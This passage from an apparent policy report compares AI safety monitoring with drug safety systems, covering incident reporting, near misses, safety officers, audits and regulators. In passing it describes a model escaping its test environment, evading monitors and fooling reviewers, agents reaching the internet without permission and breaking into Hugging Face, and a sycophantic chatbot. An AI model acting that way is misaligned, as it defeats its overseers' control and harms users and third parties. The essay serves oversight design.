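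The company still can't be sure that the amount of harm changed. Suppose use stayed the same, but a news story made people more likely to report, and 2% of harmed users complained instead of 1%. Then there were 2,000 harmful conversations in each month, and the update made no difference.

Total conversations may also be the wrong measure of exposure. Suppose use quadrupled mainly because more programmers joined, while conversations about medicines rose only from 4 million to 6 million. The rate would then have risen from 5 to 6.7 reports per million relevant conversations. This is a ratio of 1.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.3, so the company couldn't tell whether the update had made things better or worse.

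#### Finding the cause

A random sample of medical questions would give a better comparison of the two versions than the 40 users' questions. Even if the company put the users' questions to both versions many times, the comparison would be unfair to the new version, because it had already failed those questions.

Better still, the company could randomly give some users the old version for a week and compare the two groups' rates of harmful advice. News coverage and changes in use should affect both groups about equally, so a clearly higher rate with the new version would be strong evidence against the update. Drug companies can't easily run such an experiment on patients who already take their product.

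If the old version of an AI system is still available and works well, the company may not need to finish investigating before restoring it for everyone. A mistaken rollback would do far less harm than mistakenly withdrawing a drug that patients depend on.

### Catastrophes that happen only once

All these methods need several cases to compare, so they are unsuited to harms that require action after the first case, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic.

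A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model has been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the daily risk is 3/365, or about 0.8%. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year would be about 95%. The true risk could be far smaller, but the clean record alone can't show that.

#### What near misses can add

Reports of near misses, in which something dangerous happened without causing serious harm, can give some warning of a disaster. Suppose a model could cause a disaster only by escaping its test environment, evading the monitoring software and then fooling a human reviewer. If each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a million attempts. The developer might never see that happen, but it would see about 10,000 escapes per million attempts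 and could fix the test environment.

Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is probably too optimistic. A model clever enough to evade the monitoring might also be good at fooling people. If the same attempts defeated all three safeguards, the risk would be one in 100. Near-miss reports can therefore identify weak safeguards more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster.

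Incident reports can also prompt other companies to check their own systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. This is probably the best evidence so far that AI companies can learn from one another's failures.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Near misses are also likely to reveal clumsy models sooner than careful ones. A model that misbehaved only when it was very likely to succeed might leave no near misses to report. Developers would therefore still need to contain dangerous models and test them before anything went wrong.

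### Overload, liability and secrecy

#### Too many reports

ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 10,000 of them had sent a report each week, there would have been about 2.6 million reports a year, more than the FDA received about drugs in 2025. Some reports would be trivial, and organised groups could submit false ones to damage a rival.

This is the main reason Gailmard and colleagues want compulsory reporting to start with a few severe events. But some serious problems show up as many small complaints. One complaint that a chatbot is too flattering isn't an emergency, but thousands in the same week might have exposed GPT-4o's excessive flattery. Voluntary reports could catch such problems if software grouped similar reports and people checked samples from each group.

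A good reporting system might not be cheap. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that America's compulsory system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. But in Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and Ho argue that governments don't necessarily need a new agency or massive new spending. A small reporting system for AI could start inside an existing agency, but would need more staff as reports increased.

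Automated monitoring would not be enough on its own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were operational incidents that didn't necessarily injure anyone, but automated monitors probably miss many other problems too.

#### Fear of lawsuits

Companies may worry that reporting a failure will help someone sue them. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's alleged admissions against it. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts, so a nervous company can often say less. That may change because, according to Hoefer, a White House task force is designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

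Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies that report incidents promptly and honestly from punitive enforcement, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. American aviation has a similar system, in which NASA collects confidential safety reports and pilots who submit them get some protection from losing their licences.

Aviation is an imperfect model for AI. Pilots have a strong personal reason to prevent crashes because they are on the plane. An AI company can profit from a product that harms strangers, so broad immunity could reward carelessness. Governments could instead reduce fines for prompt reports while leaving victims free to sue. Compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so governments could also increase penalties for concealment.

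#### Trade secrets and security

Incident reports can reveal how a company's model works or how to attack it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could keep reports confidential and share anonymised findings with other developers. Software companies similarly fix a security flaw before they publish the details.

Complete secrecy would remove a valuable check. Public data helped outsiders warn about rofecoxib, and every system that Gailmard and colleagues compared allows at least some public access. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no mandate to combine the AI incident reports they receive or to publish them.

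Anonymity may do little to hide a company's identity when only a few companies build frontier models. An account of hundreds of agents attacking a software platform would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. Delaying publication might work better. Regulators would receive the full report immediately, and the public would receive a version without personal data or attack instructions once the company had fixed the problem.

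## Should AI developers separate safety monitoring from research and sales?

AI developers should probably separate safety monitors from research and sales, as long as this changes only who the monitors report to and not what information they can see. Japan's drug rule mainly keeps safety staff away from sales. A similar rule in an AI company would miss much of the pressure, because research and product leaders also want their models released. Separation also achieves little if those leaders can overrule a warning without anyone else hearing about it.

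The argument for separation has three premises:

1. People who gain from a release tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour.
2. Separate staff are less exposed to that pressure.
3. The better judgement that results is worth more than the knowledge that separation loses.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The second holds only under certain conditions, and nobody has properly tested the third.

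### Do people who want a release misread the evidence?

In 1995 the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues published an experiment in which pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both read the same case file. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading it, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the file. An executive who reviews safety evidence after promising a launch is in much the same position, though the participants in the experiment were students, not executives.

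In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) expects the same bias in AI companies. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have strong reasons to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results, "consciously or not". Schuett argues from incentives and doesn't present any cases of this happening.

The space shuttle *Challenger* shows how such a bias can grow without anyone lying. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By January 1986, people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, whereas before, others had to prove it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

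Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are drifting in the same way, but they admit that the evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at when a developer's safety policy changes. The company is probably learning if the changes mostly follow new safety findings, and probably drifting if the policy loosens mostly after a rival's release.

But the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had argued against it. Bayer's own scientists found that cerivastatin was unusually dangerous, and OpenAI's own testers felt something was off about GPT-4o. People close to a product can read the evidence well. In all three cases, the people who had to decide whether to act on the warning didn't act on it. The first premise therefore applies better to the people who decide on a release than to everyone who works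 on the product. Moving analysts to another department won't help much if the same executives still decide.

### Are separate staff any freer?

Staff who are formally separate can still feel pressure from the company that pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the outside firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly moved some factories to a system in which auditors were assigned by lot, earned a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

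The auditors had worked for separate firms all along. The experiment changed who chose and paid them, and whether anyone checked their work. It made these changes at the same time, so it can't show which mattered most.

A safety team inside an AI company is less separate than those auditors were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, warns of pressure on such teams to test less or sign off early to meet a release deadline. Safety staff who own shares in the company also gain from a successful release, whichever department they work in.

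Separation also doesn't help people imagine new kinds of harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that red teams, who attack a developer's models to find weaknesses, are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can think of. They would have the same blind spots in a separate department. The paper concludes that self-evaluation can't ensure safety. That is true of any single method, but in-house testers sometimes notice what automated tests miss.

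Some distance from developers may still help. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that red teams working closely with developers can fall into habits that limit their creativity.

So the second premise holds only if someone other than the release's supporters controls the monitors' pay, promotion and access to data.

### What would separation lose?

Monitors need to know how researchers trained a model. When GPT-4o started to flatter people, for example, it helped to know that OpenAI had recently added a reward based on users' ratings. A separate team that hadn't heard about the change might have spent days looking for an explanation. The Institute of Medicine opposed splitting the FDA's drug centre for a similar reason.

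AI companies can avoid some of this loss by giving a separate team the training records, the logs and the old versions of the model. The team can even sit with the researchers, as long as it reports to someone else. Informal knowledge, such as a researcher's suspicion that a test is badly designed, is harder to share. Researchers may also keep such suspicions to themselves if they know a colleague could use them to delay the project.

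Separation could also make everyone else careless, because safety would become another department's job. This is a common complaint about the "three lines of defence", a popular way to divide responsibility for risk. The first line builds the product and manages its risks, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, checks both.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, looked for evidence that the three lines of defense model reduces risk and found no high-quality studies. In one survey, 75% of internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but this shows only that it is popular. A randomised trial of company structures would be hard to run, and each company applies the model differently.

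The third premise is therefore unproven. It is most plausible when safety monitors report to a different boss but have the same information. If they also had different data and no contact with researchers, separation could easily do more harm than good.

### Which departments want the release?

In a drug company, the sales department has an obvious motive to play down safety problems. In an AI company, a research leader who has spent a year on a model and wants to see people use it may have the same motive, and so may a product leader who has promised customers a launch date. Schuett puts both research and product development in the first line of defense, so the people who challenge them should be independent of both.

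Commercial pressure can also arrive through research, as it may have done when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings.

The wider test in Japan's rule covers any department likely to hinder safety work, so it would probably apply to product leaders. Bad safety news could spoil a product launch as easily as a merger or a sale of shares, which are the ministry's own examples. Any company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer that bad news come out later. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic delayed any bad news.

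The test is harder to apply to research leaders, because the ministry tells drug safety staff to cooperate with developers. But AI researchers may keep retraining a model while people use it, and some of them help decide when to release it. An inspector could reasonably conclude that this makes them likely to hinder safety work. A law for AI should name research and product development, as the EU's voluntary code does, because that would be clearer than leaving the question to inspectors.

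OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes one executive in charge of both. A merger could give safety staff more influence over how researchers train models, but one person must then weigh a warning against a research schedule. The news came out on 11 July, the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's staff had already missed or misjudged the warnings of May and June under the old structure. A separate head of safety therefore isn't enough either.

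Drug companies have a way to stop researchers from being the only judges of their product's harms, but it comes from clinical trials, not the rules for drugs on sale. Many large trials have a safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping, as one did before Merck withdrew rofecoxib. Max Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, lists these boards in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* and notes that an equivalent is "not a standard" in AI. OpenAI had known for six weeks that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, so a similar board for dangerous AI tests might have had time to act, even though it might have been too slow to respond to a single alert.

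### Five features of independence

A company could adopt any of the following features without the others, and each can fail in its own way.

#### A named officer

When one person is responsible for monitoring, it is harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is dealing with a warning. Few developers describe such a post. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%. These scores measure only the written policies, not what companies did, and some companies have since rewritten theirs.

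The safety officer needs enough staff and money to look for safety problems, and shouldn't also be in charge of building the models. Schons estimates that drug companies spend 50–90% of their development budgets on safety and quality, while AI developers spend a low single-digit percentage. The drug figure overstates safety spending because it includes trials that also test whether a drug works, but the gap would still be large if the true figure were a third as high.

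The likely failure is that a company appoints a head of safety monitoring in name only. It could give the job to someone with two assistants and no access to the logs, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

#### A reporting line outside research and product teams

NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. An AI company could have its safety officer report both to the chief executive and directly to a board committee. The chief executive usually wants the release too, so the reporting line to the board matters more in a dispute. That line works only if the board controls the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

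The likely failure is that the board hears only what executives want it to hear. Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on managers for information. An officer who sees the board once a quarter, with the chief executive in the room, may not say much. Directors can also have divided loyalties. Many directors of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of its commercial company. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

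#### Protected written dissent

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to launch. Japan's safety managers already have a right to give written opinions. An AI company should answer objections before the launch, and it should accept vague ones. The testers who felt GPT-4o was slightly off couldn't have filled in a form that required a specific hazard and its probability.

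A company's lawyers may discourage staff from putting predictions of harm in writing, for fear of lawsuits. Executives can also answer every objection and launch anyway. According to Barkett and colleagues, people raised concerns through the proper channels before *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and managers followed procedure in overruling them. Better records would have helped the investigators but might not have prevented the accidents.

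#### Independent audit

Internal audit is a team inside the company that reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. Its job differs from the safety officer's. Schuett explains that a risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. The auditors could also take confidential complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

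Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three things that auditors could examine:

- **The model**, for example whether tests for dangerous abilities are reliable. This is the most direct check, but it goes out of date quickly as models and attacks change.
- **The systems around it**, including logs, monitoring and the response to incidents.
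- **The company's decisions**, such as who approved a release and whether anyone could have objected.

The most useful audit before the Hugging Face break-in would have been of the surrounding systems. An auditor could have sent a fake alert and checked whether it reached someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the test.

Auditors need access to logs and staff, and they need to visit often enough to keep up with new models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, so a company audited yearly could release three models between visits. They favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive information could then stay with employees.

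The EU code already calls for each company to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing systemic risk adequately. It doesn't require an internal audit team, and seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 0% on internal audit.

Senior managers can win auditors over, which Schuett calls a constant problem in other industries. Few people know both auditing and AI. Auditors also need agreed standards, but most AI risk standards predate frontier models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

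The evidence that internal audit works is modest. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units thought risk had fallen more than managers of other units did. But they may have felt safer only because someone had checked.

#### Stop authority

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release under an agreement with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that it can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee is part of the foundation's board, so it can use this power only if someone tells it about a problem in time.

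A legal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the case didn't test the power to stop a launch on safety grounds. Still, a safety officer who halts a popular launch could face the same opposition and would have much less power than a board.

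An officer's power to intervene is more likely to last if it is limited. The officer could be allowed to pause a release for seven days, after which the board would have to decide in writing. A pause causes little disruption when the old version still works. Switching off a model that hospitals or security teams already depend on could do real harm, so the officer should need stronger evidence for that.

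An officer who fears dismissal may never use the power, and executives will soon find a way around it if the officer uses it every month. An officer who approved a release also has a reason to defend that decision when warnings arrive later, much like the FDA officials who had approved a drug. Someone else should therefore review those warnings.

### One warning, three designs

Suppose a developer gives an updated chatbot to 1% of its users for a week and keeps another 1% on the old version for comparison. It plans to release the update to everyone on Thursday. On Monday an analyst finds nine conversations in which the new version agreed with a user's paranoid belief that relatives were poisoning them. The old version did this three times.

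The evidence is ambiguous. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the 12 conversations would be equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of nine or more coming from the new version would be 299 in 4,096, or about 7%. The head of product can truthfully say that the difference isn't statistically significant, and the analyst that the rate has tripled and that, if the difference is real, a full release would add about 600 such conversations a week.

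Another week of testing would help a lot. If both rates stayed the same, the totals would be 18 and six, and the chance of such a lopsided split would be about 1%.

| Design | Who can delay the release | Who can overrule the warning | Who can conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inside the product team | The head of product | The head of product | The head of product, from everyone else |
| A separate team that advises | The chief executive | The chief executive | The product team, if it controls the logs, or the chief executive, from the board |
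| A separate officer who can halt the release | The officer for seven days, then the board | The board, in writing | The product team, if it controls the logs, or the officer |

If the analyst works in the product team, the head of product hears about the problem first and may fix it by Wednesday, because the people who made the update are in the same room. But if the fix is difficult, the head of product can decide the nine conversations are noise and leave them out of the launch summary. This needn't be dishonest, since launch summaries usually leave out results that aren't significant.

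With a separate advisory team, the analyst's manager has no stake in the launch and can recommend waiting a week. The chief executive weighs this against the head of product's recommendation and may still launch on Thursday. The team's recommendation is on record, but the board may not see it until after something has gone wrong.

An officer with stop authority can order the extra week. The head of product can appeal to the board, which then has to take responsibility for the decision. If the nine conversations were a fluke, the company has lost a week and the officer has lost some credibility, which may make the next pause harder to order.

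No design helps if the warning never reaches the monitors. Schuett cites a critic of the three lines model who observed that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. If the product team controls the logs and files the nine conversations under "tone", a separate officer will see no reason to intervene. A company that can make only one improvement should probably give its monitors direct access to the logs.

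### Would outside regulators matter more?

All these structures are weak if the chief executive and the board agree to ignore a warning. A regulator that can demand the evidence and punish the company doesn't have this problem. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, stressed in its study of the FDA that the agency makes companies hand over internal documents and then does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the companies' own. Doctors, insurers and whistleblowers have caught problems that the regulator missed.

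In drug development, Schons writes, many of the outside firms and professionals involved can lose their licences or even go to prison if they do their work badly. A drug company that wanted to hide a problem might therefore need several people to stay silent at great risk to themselves. AI has fewer such outsiders, the AI Now Institute notes, and nobody in the role of the doctor, who has a duty to the patient.

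Outside checks have already helped with AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

But outside regulators can fail too, especially if they depend on the company for expertise. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Barkett and colleagues report that when the agency's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. An AI regulator would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way, because most of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that built them.

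Regulators are also slow. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update within four days, probably before a regulator could have obtained the data. A safety officer with stop authority matters more for harms that spread quickly and that the company can reverse, while a regulator matters more for harms that build up slowly or that the company would rather hide.

The two also strengthen each other. An officer who wants to delay a launch has a much better argument if releasing the model could cost the company 3% of its turnover. Without penalties, companies may aim low. One person interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that their company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety.

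Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could be useful if its members agreed to give their safety officers the same powers, because none would then lose ground to the others by doing so. But the companies would write their own rules, and any of them could presumably leave.

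If a government had to choose between an outside regulator and independent safety officers within companies, it should probably choose the regulator, provided the regulator had real access and could impose serious penalties. The regulator could later require companies to appoint independent officers.
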